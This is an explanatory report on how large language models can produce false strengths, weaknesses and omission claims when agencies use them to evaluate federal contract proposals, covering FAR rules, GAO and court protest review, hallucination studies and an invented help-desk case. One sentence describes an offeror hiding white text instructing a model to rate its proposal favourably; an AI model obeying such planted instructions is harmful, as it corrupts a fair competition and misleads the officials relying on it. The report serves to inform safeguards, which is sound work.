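# False AI findings in federal proposal evaluation: how agencies can log, check and document AI use in source selection

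## How federal source selection works and how protests review it

In source selection, a United States government agency evaluates proposals from competing companies, called offerors, and chooses a contractor. Officials read each proposal against criteria the agency published beforehand and write down its merits and flaws. One official then decides which proposal offers the government the best value. A losing offeror can challenge the result in a bid protest.

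Agencies have begun to use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to help evaluate proposals. The models can summarize a proposal of several hundred pages, check it for missing parts or draft a list of its strengths and weaknesses. They can also hallucinate, meaning they produce a statement that reads as fact but is false or unsupported, such as a weakness that the proposal does not contain. An evaluator who catches the error early can remove it before it does any harm, but if it reaches the official who chooses the winner, a company can lose a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

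### Two versions of the rules

The rules for these competitions are in Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing code that executive agencies share. Part 15 currently exists in two versions. The codified text on source selection, *Subpart 15.3* (2026), is still on acquisition.gov in an edition effective 13 March 2026, but most contracting officers no longer work from it. An executive order of April 2025 started a rewrite of the whole regulation, and the council that maintains the FAR posted its model replacement for Part 15 on 30 September 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025).

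Agencies adopt the model text through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified regulation. The Department of Health and Human Services did so in November 2025, according to Johnson's *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2* (2026). DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) has required defense contracting officers to use the new text since 16 March 2026. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the model deviations, the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The FAR Council proposed a permanent version of Part 15 on 18 September 2026 and set a comment deadline of 19 October, but it gave no date for a final rule.

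Many of the section numbers have changed. Edwards's November 2025 review, *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, shows the old and new tables of contents side by side. The sections relevant to evaluation correspond roughly as follows.

| Subject | Codified FAR | Overhauled FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 15.001 | 15.001 |
| Responsibilities | 15.303 | 15.201 |
| Evaluation factors | 15.304 | 15.104 |
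| Proposal evaluation | 15.305 | 15.202 |
| Exchanges with offerors | 15.306 | 15.202 to 15.204 |
| Source selection decision | 15.308 | 15.205 |
| Debriefing after award | 15.506 | 15.301 |

The codified wording will stay relevant to protests for some time. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency that also decides protests, issued *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) in May 2026. That decision concerned an Army competition whose solicitation dated from May 2025, four months before the model text existed.

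### From solicitation to award

A competition opens when the agency issues a solicitation, usually a request for proposals. The agency uses it to describe the work, tell offerors what to submit and name the evaluation factors, such as technical approach, past performance and price. FAR 15.304 requires the agency to state every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, along with their relative importance. The agency must normally also say whether the other factors combined are significantly more important than price, about equal to it, or significantly less important. It does not have to disclose its rating method.

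The Defense Intelligence Agency's handbook for its own buyers, DIA (2010), is old but describes the roles plainly. The Source Selection Evaluation Board (SSEB, or evaluation board) evaluates the proposals, and an optional advisory council of senior officials compares them. The Source Selection Authority (SSA, or selection authority) chooses among them. The contracting officer is the selection authority unless the agency head appoints somebody else, and controls the exchanges with offerors in either case.

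Board members commonly read the proposals on their own first, then meet and agree on a consensus report. The report is built from findings, each of which records one judgement that a proposal has a strength, a weakness or a deficiency, and the reason for it. The findings support a rating for each factor, which may be a colour, an adjective, a number or a rank.

After the board reports its results, the agency may award the contract immediately, if it gave notice of that possibility in the solicitation, or open talks with a shortlist of offerors called the competitive range. These talks are called discussions in the codified text and negotiations in the overhauled text. Under both versions, the contracting officer must tell each shortlisted offeror about its deficiencies and significant weaknesses, but need not mention ordinary weaknesses. An offeror can therefore dispute a false finding of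 a deficiency during the talks. If the false finding is an ordinary weakness, or if the agency holds no talks, the offeror may learn of the mistake only after the contract has gone to someone else, if at all.

The SSA then compares the proposals. In the simplest kind of competition, the lowest-priced acceptable proposal wins. Larger purchases often use a tradeoff, in which the SSA may pay more for a better proposal but must record why the benefits justify the extra cost. FAR 15.308 does not require the SSA to quantify those benefits. In the Army competition just mentioned, the SSA accepted a price about $29.4 million higher for a proposal he judged technically superior.

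That reasoning goes into a source selection decision document. In the Army's supplement to the FAR (AFARS), *5115.308 Source selection decision* requires a single summary document that explains the decision, sets out the SSA's reasoning and is fit for release to GAO. A false finding that reaches this document becomes part of the government's official account of why one company won.

Losing offerors can ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains the result. Under the codified FAR 15.506, the agency must cover the significant weaknesses and deficiencies in the offeror's proposal, the overall prices and technical ratings of the offeror and the winner, and a summary of the reasons for the award. The agency does not hand over the evaluation file, but the debriefing is often the first chance for someone who knows the proposal well to recognise a false finding.

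### What counts as a finding

FAR 15.001 defines a weakness as a flaw in the proposal that increases the risk of unsuccessful contract performance. A significant weakness is a flaw that appreciably increases that risk. The codified text defines a deficiency as either a material failure to meet a government requirement or a combination of significant weaknesses that raises the risk to an unacceptable level.

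That section does not define "strength", and agencies supply their own definitions. The Defense Department's source selection procedures treat a strength as an aspect of a proposal that has merit, or exceeds a requirement, in a way that will benefit the government during performance. Edwards complains that the definition of weakness still depends on the word "flaw", which could mean almost anything. Because the regulation leaves "flaw" open, evaluators must in practice rely on the second half of the definition, and an evaluator who cannot explain how a feature of the proposal raises the risk of failure has not found a weakness.

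A rule proposed in September 2026 would change the definition of a deficiency, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). A proposal would be deficient if it failed to conform to a material term of the solicitation, such as price, quantity, quality or delivery. The definition would no longer cover accumulated weaknesses. Deficiencies would then depend more on whether a proposal complies with a stated term, which is what agencies use automated compliance checkers to assess.

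A sound finding has four parts: a citation to a passage in the proposal, the solicitation criterion it relates to, the reason the passage is good or bad under that criterion, and the effect on the risk or quality of performance. No FAR section prescribes this form, but it follows from the definition of weakness and from the duty in FAR 15.305 to document the strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks that support an evaluation.

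One significant strength that GAO examined in the Army case shows all four. The passage described how the winning offeror, Southwest Range Services, managed knowledge through a cost management system, a library of standard procedures and a training system. The criterion was the offeror's approach to realigning incumbent staff to minimise interruption of services. The evaluators' reason was that staff already worked with these tools, so the Army would need fewer system migrations and new processes. The effect was lower risk to the mission.

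TRAX International, the protester, objected that the government owned the cost management system and required every offeror to use it, so crediting Southwest Range for it amounted to an unannounced criterion. GAO checked the proposal, the evaluation and the solicitation and found that the credit was for how Southwest Range would use its tools together. GAO could settle the point because the record held each part of the finding separately, whereas it would have had nothing to compare if the record had contained only a remark that the transition plan was "superior."

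### The duty to keep to stated factors and the duty to decide

FAR 15.305 requires an agency to evaluate proposals "solely on the factors and subfactors specified in the solicitation". Protest lawyers call a breach of this duty the use of an unstated evaluation criterion. The duty comes from two statutes cited in the regulation, so rewriting the regulation cannot remove it.

Under this duty, an AI-written finding can fail in two ways. It may be false about the proposal, as when a model reports that a staffing plan omits surge capacity that the plan covers on page 40. It may also describe the proposal accurately but judge it on something outside the solicitation's criteria, as when a model marks an offeror down for lacking a certification that the solicitation never requested. An evaluator who checks findings only against the proposal will miss the second kind of error.

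FAR 15.308 requires the SSA to base the decision on a comparative assessment of the proposals against all the criteria in the solicitation. The SSA may use reports and analyses that others prepare, but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The codified text cites no statute for the independent judgment requirement, so an agency that bases an AI policy on it should quote section 15.205 from its own deviation.

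Subpart 15.3 refers to limits on the use of support contractors' staff in proposal evaluation but does not mention software. The general rule therefore determines whether an SSA who relies on a model's analysis has still exercised independent judgement. *AI in Government Source Selection*, an article from George Mason University's centre for government contracting, argues that the answer depends on who holds decision authority. It expects problems where officials adopt a model's conclusions without meaningful review, cannot explain them, or take part only as a formality. The article is informed opinion and cites no ruling on the point, but its view fits the wording of the rule.

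Independent judgement also offers limited protection against false findings. It determines who must decide, but the SSA need not reread every proposal, and in a large competition few could. If the board has signed a report containing an invented weakness, an SSA can weigh that report independently and still rely on a false finding. The people who compare the findings with the proposal have to catch such errors earlier.

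### How GAO and the court review an evaluation

An offeror can protest to the agency itself, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. Rules proposed in June 2026 would strengthen agency protests. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026), a summary by the law firm Schwabe, lists fuller disclosure by the agency and a 35-day target. *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process*, an article in the trade outlet FedScoop, described the package as moving protests from GAO to the agencies, but the rule text it quotes covers only confidence in agency protests, data about them and management's response to them. GAO's power to hear protests comes from statute, so a change to the FAR cannot repeal it.

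GAO belongs to the legislative branch and issues recommendations, which agencies nearly always follow. The Court of Federal Claims is a trial court that can order an agency to stop or redo a procurement. A company that loses at GAO can file a new case at the court, which reviews the agency's decision rather than GAO's recommendation and owes GAO's opinion no deference. Appeals from the court go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

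GAO and the court review the agency's evaluation rather than evaluating the proposals again. GAO asks whether the evaluation was reasonable and consistent with the stated criteria and procurement law, and a protester's disagreement with the agency's judgement is not enough to win. The court applies the standard of general administrative law and sets aside a decision that was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. Under both tests, evaluators have wide discretion on matters of opinion, such as whether a management structure is efficient, but much less on matters of fact, and none to find that a proposal lacks a page it contains.

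The Army case shows how closely GAO reads when a dispute is factual. TRAX cited a 97 percent figure in Southwest Range's proposal and argued that the Army had wrongly credited Southwest Range with a plan to keep all incumbent staff. GAO read the surrounding pages, found that the figure described the start of the earlier contract in 2019, and upheld the credit. GAO would check a hallucinated weakness against the proposal in the same way, if the protester can identify it and the record shows what the evaluators wrote.

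An agency must also judge all offerors evenhandedly. A protester who complains of uneven credit must show that its proposal was "substantively indistinguishable from, or nearly identical to" the winner's on the point in question. TRAX failed this test because its organisation chart showed several departments reporting through a deputy manager, while Southwest Range's showed departments reporting directly to the programme manager. An AI tool might flag a feature in one proposal and miss the same feature in another. Each finding might look reasonable alone, and the unfairness would appear only when someone compared the proposals.

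Both forums rely on the record made at the time. The court reviews the administrative record, the body of agency material behind the decision. Since the Federal Circuit's 2009 ruling in *Axiom Resource Management v. United States*, it has admitted new evidence only where effective review would otherwise be impossible. GAO is somewhat more flexible and will consider a later explanation that fills in detail and fits the contemporaneous record. It gives little weight to new judgements that an agency makes while defending against a protest, a position associated with its 1997 decision in *Boeing Sikorsky Aircraft Support*. An evaluator who says months later that she checked the model's output against the proposal is therefore in a much better position if a note from the week of the evaluation confirms it.

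Finally, the protester must show prejudice. GAO asks whether the protester would have had a substantial chance of winning without the agency's mistake, and the court uses a similar test. This requirement decides many cases in which the agency made a mistake. For example, the Army conceded that it had given TRAX one weakness in error, but GAO still denied the protest, chiefly because the SSA had not relied on that weakness in choosing between the proposals.

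A protester must therefore prove that a finding is false and also show that it was used in the comparison that decided the award. The easiest case to win would be one where the SSA cited a false weakness in the protester's proposal as a reason to pay a competitor's higher price. A false strength in the winner's evaluation can do as much damage but is harder to discover, because the losing company does not have the winner's proposal to check it against.

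### Where a model can enter

A George Mason University article distinguishes three kinds of tool commonly called AI. Rules-based software counts pages and checks for attachments. Machine-learning classifiers sort text into categories. Generative models, the kind that can hallucinate, write summaries, draft evaluation narratives and recommend strengths or weaknesses. According to the article, agencies will probably start with administrative tasks and later move towards comparison and tradeoff reasoning. Mapping these uses onto the stages of a source selection shows five points where a generative model can introduce an error into an evaluation.

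| Entry point | What the model does | What an error can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Compares the proposal with the solicitation's instructions and requirements | A false "missing" can become a deficiency and remove an offeror from the competition; a false "present" can hide a competitor's real deficiency |
| Summary | Condenses the proposal, often factor by factor | An omitted feature can cost an offeror a strength; an invented or misplaced detail can seed a weakness in several evaluators' notes at once |
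| Draft finding | Proposes a strength, weakness or deficiency with a reason | A false or irrelevant finding can enter the board's report and shift the rating for that factor |
| Consensus text | Merges individual evaluators' notes into one report | The text can gain a finding that no evaluator made, lose a dissent, or turn a weakness into a significant weakness |
| Decision document | Drafts the comparison of proposals and the tradeoff | A false difference between offerors can become a stated reason for the award, which bears directly on prejudice and on the SSA's independent judgement |

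Errors in the tasks lower in the table do more harm and are harder to check. An evaluator can confirm in a minute whether a required attachment exists. But when a model drafts the tradeoff, it works from reports that summarize other reports, so verifying one sentence may require tracing it back through the consensus text and the individual notes to the proposal itself.

AI summaries of proposals are riskier than their usual place on lists of safe uses suggests. A George Mason University article counts summarisation among the lower-risk functions with which an agency might begin, but it also gives a hypothetical case in which summaries lead to a protest. An agency uses a tool to summarise twenty long cybersecurity proposals, and an offeror later protests that the summaries left out its key technical advantages. The evaluators still read the proposals and remain responsible for the ratings,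 but they cannot explain why the tool put some elements ahead of others. An omission is harder to catch than an invented weakness because it leaves no text to check, and an evaluator who has read the summary first may not notice that anything is missing.

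## How language models produce false findings about a proposal

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. When an evaluator pastes in a proposal and asks for its weaknesses, the proposal becomes part of that text and usually makes true statements more likely. But the model does not check the finished sentence against the proposal unless the tool includes that step. A false weakness comes from the same process as a true one and can be just as well written.

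### Errors about the world and errors about a document

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. One is an error about the world, which a model makes when it answers from its training and gets a fact wrong. For example, models that write software sometimes tell the user to install a package that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five recent models did this in 3.63 to 5.02 percent of their package mentions. The best of the five had almost the same rate as the best model of 2024.

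An error about a document misstates text that the user supplied. This kind of error matters more in source selection because findings are claims about a proposal. A true statement about a company can still misstate what its proposal says. For example, a model may report that an offeror holds a quality certificate because the model's training data mentioned one. If the proposal never mentions the certificate, evaluators who accept the finding credit the offeror with something it did not submit, even if the company does hold it.

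A high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a tool will report a proposal accurately. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026) compared more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam and defined factuality as the ability to answer objective knowledge questions. The city's advisers also wanted to know how well the models work with the city's own documents, but the first version of the benchmark did not test this. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, scores hallucination separately from summarisation and question answering. No model came first on every criterion, so an agency would need to test a tool on the specific task the agency plans to use it for.

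### How each kind of false finding arises

An invented weakness is a flaw that a model reports in a proposal that does not have it. Training data include many reviews and audit reports, so some complaints are likely to follow a given kind of document, such as a complaint about thin staffing after a transition plan. If the prompt asks for a weakness and the proposal has no obvious one, a stock complaint can be the most probable next sentence. The expected form of the output may also lead a model to invent content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes three commercial tools that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone calls, where none can take place, by rewriting what the patient said as something the doctor found. An evaluation form with an empty box for weaknesses may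 similarly lead a model to invent one.

A false page reference makes a finding look better supported than it is. In a plain chat tool, the model generates the page number in the same way as the words around it, without looking anything up. Other tools retrieve passages and use software to add the references, which ensures that the cited page exists but not that it supports the claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three commercial tools on supplied documents. One answer made a claim about lawmakers and Chinese policy that appeared nowhere in the document it cited. *TADDLE* (2026) classifies faults in AI-written reviews of scientific papers, including citing a section or figure without showing how it supports the criticism. Some wrong references are harmless, for example when the tool counts pages from the cover and the offeror numbers them from the introduction. An evaluator who finds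 nothing on the cited page cannot tell at first whether the finding is unsupported or only the page number is wrong.

A model can also miss a passage and report that "the offeror does not address X" when it does. A single sentence anywhere in the proposal can prove such a claim wrong. That sentence may use different words from the solicitation, such as "overflow staffing" for "surge capacity", or it may be in an appendix that the model never received. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this type of error "Neglect" and give a real case from scientific reviewing. A reviewer complained that the authors had tested their method only on a language model unavailable to the public, but the paper reported results with a public model in an appendix.

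Text from one company's proposal can end up in the evaluation of another. Offerors answer the same solicitation, so their proposals share headings, order and much of their vocabulary. If evaluators load several proposals into one workspace, a retrieved paragraph about opening hours may not contain the name of the company that wrote it. In a long chat, an earlier proposal can remain in the model's input after the evaluator has moved on to the next. A mix-up can give one company credit that another earned, and the company that earned it may receive none.

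A model applies an unstated criterion when it judges a proposal by general ideas of what a good proposal contains. This happens most easily if the evaluator supplies the proposal without the solicitation, but it can happen even with the solicitation. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews of scientific papers often departed from the guidelines for reviewers. An outdated solicitation could also lead to false findings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested two small models on nine correct answers, with and without a register that wrongly listed the answers' source clauses as replaced. With the register, one model rejected all nine answers, compared with six without it, and the other rejected eight, compared with four. A test of nine answers about three clauses can only suggest a hypothesis, but agencies often amend solicitations, and an evaluator could easily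 upload an outdated version.

Unsupported strengths come partly from the proposals themselves, which are sales documents. An offeror writes that its transition method is proven and low-risk, and the model repeats the claim as an evaluator's finding. The model can also turn a promise ("will provide") into an accomplishment ("has demonstrated"). *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports an extreme case in which 5 of 31 reviews by a Llama model turned into runs of short compliments without evidence, one of them ending with 64 in a row. No evaluator would sign that review, but one unsupported compliment among several sound findings is much harder to notice.

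The last type is generic wording, which may be literally true but hides the differences between proposals. Models tend to produce common phrases, and a summary has to drop detail. If one company offers a four-hour response and another offers next-day service, "responsive support" describes both, and the selection authority loses a reason to prefer one over the other. *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (National Law Review, 2026), a legal commentary, treats repeated phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail" as a possible sign of undisclosed AI use. It offers no data for this, and human evaluators used that phrase long before they had language models. A finding that relies on the phrase needs more detail, whether a person or a model wrote it.

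### Extraction, retrieval and prompts

Some false findings begin with errors in extracting the proposal's text, before the model receives it. A PDF stores characters and their positions on the page, but often not which cells form a table row or which column to read first, so extraction software has to infer this. If it misreads a table of response times, it can put the four-hour figure for urgent faults beside the label for routine ones. A model that repeats the extracted text exactly will then misstate the proposal. The software may also miss text in scanned pages or diagrams.

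The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, ran into this problem when they produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converted every PDF to plain text and gave the model both versions. A few papers with unusual graphics still needed manual conversion. Authors and reviewers liked the reviews overall, but some complained of errors in reading equations and tables. The paper gives no rate for extraction errors, so it confirms that the problem persists despite careful engineering but doesn't show how common it is. Proposals also contain many tables, for staffing, prices and service levels.

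Retrieval can keep relevant pages from reaching the model. Many tools split a long document into passages, compare each one with the user's question and supply only the closest matches. A relevant page can be left out because its wording differs from the question. If the supplied passages do not mention surge capacity, the model may report that the offeror has none, even though the omitted pages may describe it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by models, describes the same confusion in a different task. Without an explicit rule, a simple model judge treated evidence that did not mention a claim as evidence against it. The project added the rule and three worked examples to the prompt.

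The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to report false weaknesses. "List three weaknesses" leaves no room for finding only two, or none. "List any weaknesses" is better, but still suggests that some exist. In a survey by Biswas and colleagues, authors and reviewers rated the conference's AI reviews as more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues. In a source selection, that overemphasis can turn a minor issue into a weakness.

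*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how models review sound work. It measured the share of clearly false criticisms that several review systems made of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, none with planted errors. The share was below 10 percent for most systems. Among the stronger systems, only 3 percent of general criticisms were clearly false, compared with 30 percent of criticisms of the mathematics in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

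Detailed instructions did not reliably lower the share of criticisms that were false. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request with a 978-line prompt, GPT-5.5 made 69 criticisms of the machine-learning papers instead of 131, but the number of false ones fell only from 12 to 9. The false share therefore rose from about 9 to 13 percent. In astrophysics, the same change lowered the model's false share from 8.7 to 3.4 percent. None of the prompts demanded a fixed number of flaws, so the study does not measure the harm of such a demand. Models also did most of the judging, and the study left out questions such as whether a paper's experiments were adequate, which are the closest equivalent to "the proposal lacks sufficient detail".

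Warning a model not to invent information can make it fail to report information that is in the text. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested prompts with this kind of warning. Faithfulness scores rose, but one model, ChatGPT-5-mini, scored high by declining to answer, including when the text contained the answer. An evaluator who adds such a warning may get fewer invented weaknesses but more false claims that the proposal omits something.

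An offeror could also hide text in its proposal, such as white text on a white page, that instructs a model to rate the proposal favourably.

### Error rates on supplied documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, built a database of made-up facts, used templates to generate documents from it and asked 35 models questions about them. Answers could be checked against the database, so no person or model had to judge them. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to these questions was fabricated, and Roig calls the share of such answers the fabrication rate.

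The table shows the rates for five of the models, each at the randomness setting that produced the fewest inventions. At 400 words a page, the three input lengths are very roughly 60, 240 and 375 pages.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
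| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |

The median model invented an answer to about a quarter of these questions even at the shortest length, and all 11 models tested at the longest length did so at least 10 percent of the time. A full proposal with its appendices can be that long. Testing a tool on short samples can be misleading. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at 60 pages but the worst of the 11 at 375. Setting the randomness to zero, which people often recommend for factual work, does not solve the problem either. In slightly more than half of the combinations Roig tested, a higher setting produced fewer invented answers.

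A model that is good at finding facts can still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90 percent of the questions about facts in a single document, but made up answers to 53 percent of the questions that had no answer. An agency that tests a tool only by asking for facts it knows are in a proposal would not detect these made-up answers.

Roig's fabrication rate measures something close to an invented weakness, but the questions presuppose something false, which makes the error more likely. An open-ended request for weaknesses might produce fewer inventions, or more. All 35 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the rates do not apply to the commercial models an agency might rent.

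*Not Wrong, But Untrue* tested commercial products and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers about a set of supplied documents. ChatGPT hallucinated in 6 of 15 answers, Gemini in 4 of 10, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them, in 2 of 15. Retrieval with citations may explain NotebookLM's better result, but the gap could be partly chance because the sample was so small. The products have also changed since September 2025.

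*GRACE* (2026) splits a model's answer into reasoning steps and measures the share that do not follow from the supplied text. The share was 30.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Three mid-sized open models averaged 23.8 percent and five smaller ones 43.7 percent. A bad step does not always lead to a bad conclusion, so these figures are not rates of false findings. The most common faults in its test of inference were misreadings of an argument and claims that went further than the text allowed, which is also how an unsupported strength arises.

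Song and colleagues come nearest to measuring false findings. They collected 9,267 comments from reviews of 217 scientific papers, with experts' judgements of whether each comment was right, and looked for four factual errors: misreading the paper, claiming it lacks something it contains, asserting something with no basis in it, and summarising it wrongly. These errors appeared in 4.8 percent of comments on language-technology papers and 2.5 percent on natural-science papers. At the higher rate, a report with 40 findings would contain about two false ones. The percentages show that some errors of this kind are normal in expert review, but they pool comments by people and AI systems, so they cannot show whether models do worse. An agency that wants to know what a tool has changed would need the error rate of its unaided evaluators for comparison.

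The evidence is even thinner for three failure types. None of these studies measures how often a model credits one bidder's text to another. The closest measure is Roig's set of questions that span several documents, on which most models scored lowest. Qwen3 14B, for instance, answered 83 percent of single-document questions correctly but only 44 percent of those that needed several documents. But the multi-document questions also involve counting and adding, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model confused its sources. The tests almost completely miss unstated criteria and generic wording, because a finding can accurately reflect the proposal and still apply the wrong standard or contain nothing useful.

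### Why false claims of absence are hard to measure

Most tests of faithfulness measure whether a model adds information that is not in the document. A model that wrongly answers "the document does not say" has added nothing, so it can score well. Roig marks that answer wrong on single-document questions, but counts it together with every other wrong answer.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text. The researchers gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best average score was 71.2 percent, even though the material averaged only about 5,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in poems and most in computer code.

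Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' design is the cause. A model produces each word by weighing the parts of its input against one another, through a mechanism called attention, and a gap gives it nothing to weigh. Putting a visible marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7 percent on average, which supports this explanation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The score also combines two errors, missing a real gap and reporting one that does not exist, so it does not show how often the second occurs.

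The difficulty persists in more realistic work. Fox, who works for an AI evaluation company, and colleagues took accurate medical notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then asked eight versions of a model judge to score both copies against the transcript of the consultation. The judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94 percent of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when one had been removed, where 50 percent is chance. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Tests with planted errors may overstate how well the tools perform, because the review systems tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real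 mistakes than on planted contradictions.

These experiments mainly measure how often a model overlooks real omissions. In source selection, that error would let an incomplete proposal pass a compliance check. A false "does not address" finding is the reverse error. A low rate of one does not imply a low rate of the other, since a tool that reported gaps everywhere would never overlook a real one.

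Fox and colleagues found that when the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of them flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones, so their warnings were almost no help in identifying incomplete notes. Two other methods, which listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, had false alarm rates of 2.7 and 6.2 percent. These figures come closest to measuring how often AI alone wrongly reports content as missing, but a medical note is far shorter than a proposal, and the two methods still missed most of the omissions.

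Even a careful test designer can be wrong about whether a document lacks something. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every mention of a fact from a note, and a panel of models accepted only 71 of the results. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Proposals also repeat information across the executive summary, the technical volume and the staffing tables, so one search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the information is missing.

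### An invented example: the help-desk proposal

In this invented case, an agency wants a contractor to run its computer help desk. Under the solicitation, evaluators will consider how quickly each offeror restores service to users. One company, Alder, promises in a table on page 14 to respond to every reported fault within four hours. On page 22, Alder describes how it trains its staff and does not mention response times.

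An evaluator uploads Alder's proposal and asks the tool for strengths and weaknesses under the technical factor, with page references. One item in the answer reads: "Weakness: the offeror proposes a next-business-day response to reported faults (p. 22), which increases the risk of prolonged outages for users." Alder did not propose a next-business-day response, but the item looks like a sound finding because it has a citation, a link to the criterion, a reason and an effect on performance.

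The answer does not show where the error came from. Extraction may have scrambled the table on page 14, or retrieval may have skipped that page. The model could have supplied "next-business-day service" from training, since the term is common in support contracts, or picked it up from a rival's proposal in the same workspace. To find out, someone would need the text that the tool received as well as its answer.

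The evaluator has read a hundred pages of Alder's proposal that week and does not remember the table. She copies the weakness into her notes. A colleague working from the same AI summary writes "slow response to faults" in his. When the board meets to agree on its report, the two evaluators appear to have reached the same view independently, although both relied on that summary. A third member looks at page 22, finds only the training plan and assumes the page number is wrong. The board keeps the weakness but deletes the page reference, which was the clearest sign that the finding was false.

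Because the solicitation mentions speed of restoration, the board gives the weakness some weight and rates Alder's technical approach "acceptable" instead of "good". The agency awards the contract without discussions, so Alder has no chance to point to page 14. In the decision document, the selection authority writes that a competitor's faster response justifies a price $2 million higher, although that competitor promised the same four hours as Alder.

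The error might not have changed the award if the selection authority had never relied on it, as with the weakness the Army conceded in the TRAX protest. Nobody proved that AI wrote that weakness.

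## Trials in which models scored or checked proposals

Researchers have tested models on ranking requests for laboratory time, scoring grant applications and checking offers for required content. None of these trials, and apparently no other published trial, measured how often a model reports a false weakness in a real federal contract proposal. Most of these trials compared a model's scores or decisions with those of human experts. That comparison can show whether a model sorts proposals roughly as experts do, but those deciding a bid protest also examine the reasons behind a rating.

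### Ranking beam-time proposals

The trial closest to a federal competition used proposals to the Spallation Neutron Source, a Department of Energy facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Scientists apply for time on its instruments, called beamlines, and the facility receives more than 500 proposals in a typical round. At most three experts score each one. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would rank past proposals for three beamlines in an order similar to the experts'.

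The researchers converted each two-page PDF to text and gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, every possible pair of proposals from the same round, one pair at a time. They prompted the model to summarise both proposals, compare them and explain which was better before naming a winner or declaring a tie. The researchers prefer comparisons to separate scores because a facility with limited time needs to know which proposals are stronger than others, and because reviewers who each see only a few proposals may use the scoring scale differently.

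To turn the wins into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each proposal a strength, s. The probability that proposal i beats proposal j is then:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A proposal with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The software starts with equal strengths and adjusts them until they best fit the recorded results, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It then ranks the proposals by strength. One odd result has little effect in a large round, because a proposal's place depends on all its comparisons.

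The drawback is that ranking N proposals takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair. A round of 30 proposals needs 435 comparisons and a round of 70 needs 2,415. Doubling the number of proposals roughly quadruples the work, which makes the method impractical for human reviewers. The model's comparisons cost about half a cent each, so ranking 30 proposals cost about $2. Ding and colleagues estimate that one expert review costs about $55, on the rough assumption that it takes an hour.

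Most source selections have far fewer competitors, and six offerors make only 15 pairs, so cost would rarely be an obstacle. Proposal length is a bigger problem. The prompts in the beam-time study averaged about 4,900 tokens for two proposals together, but a single contract proposal with its appendices can run to 200,000 tokens.

Ding and colleagues compared the model's ranking with the experts' using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds and clustered around 0.6. When the researchers left out the 10 percent of proposals on which the rankings differed most, every correlation was at least 0.5, but removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement. They also broke ties in each ranking with the scores from the other, which may have raised the correlations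 slightly.

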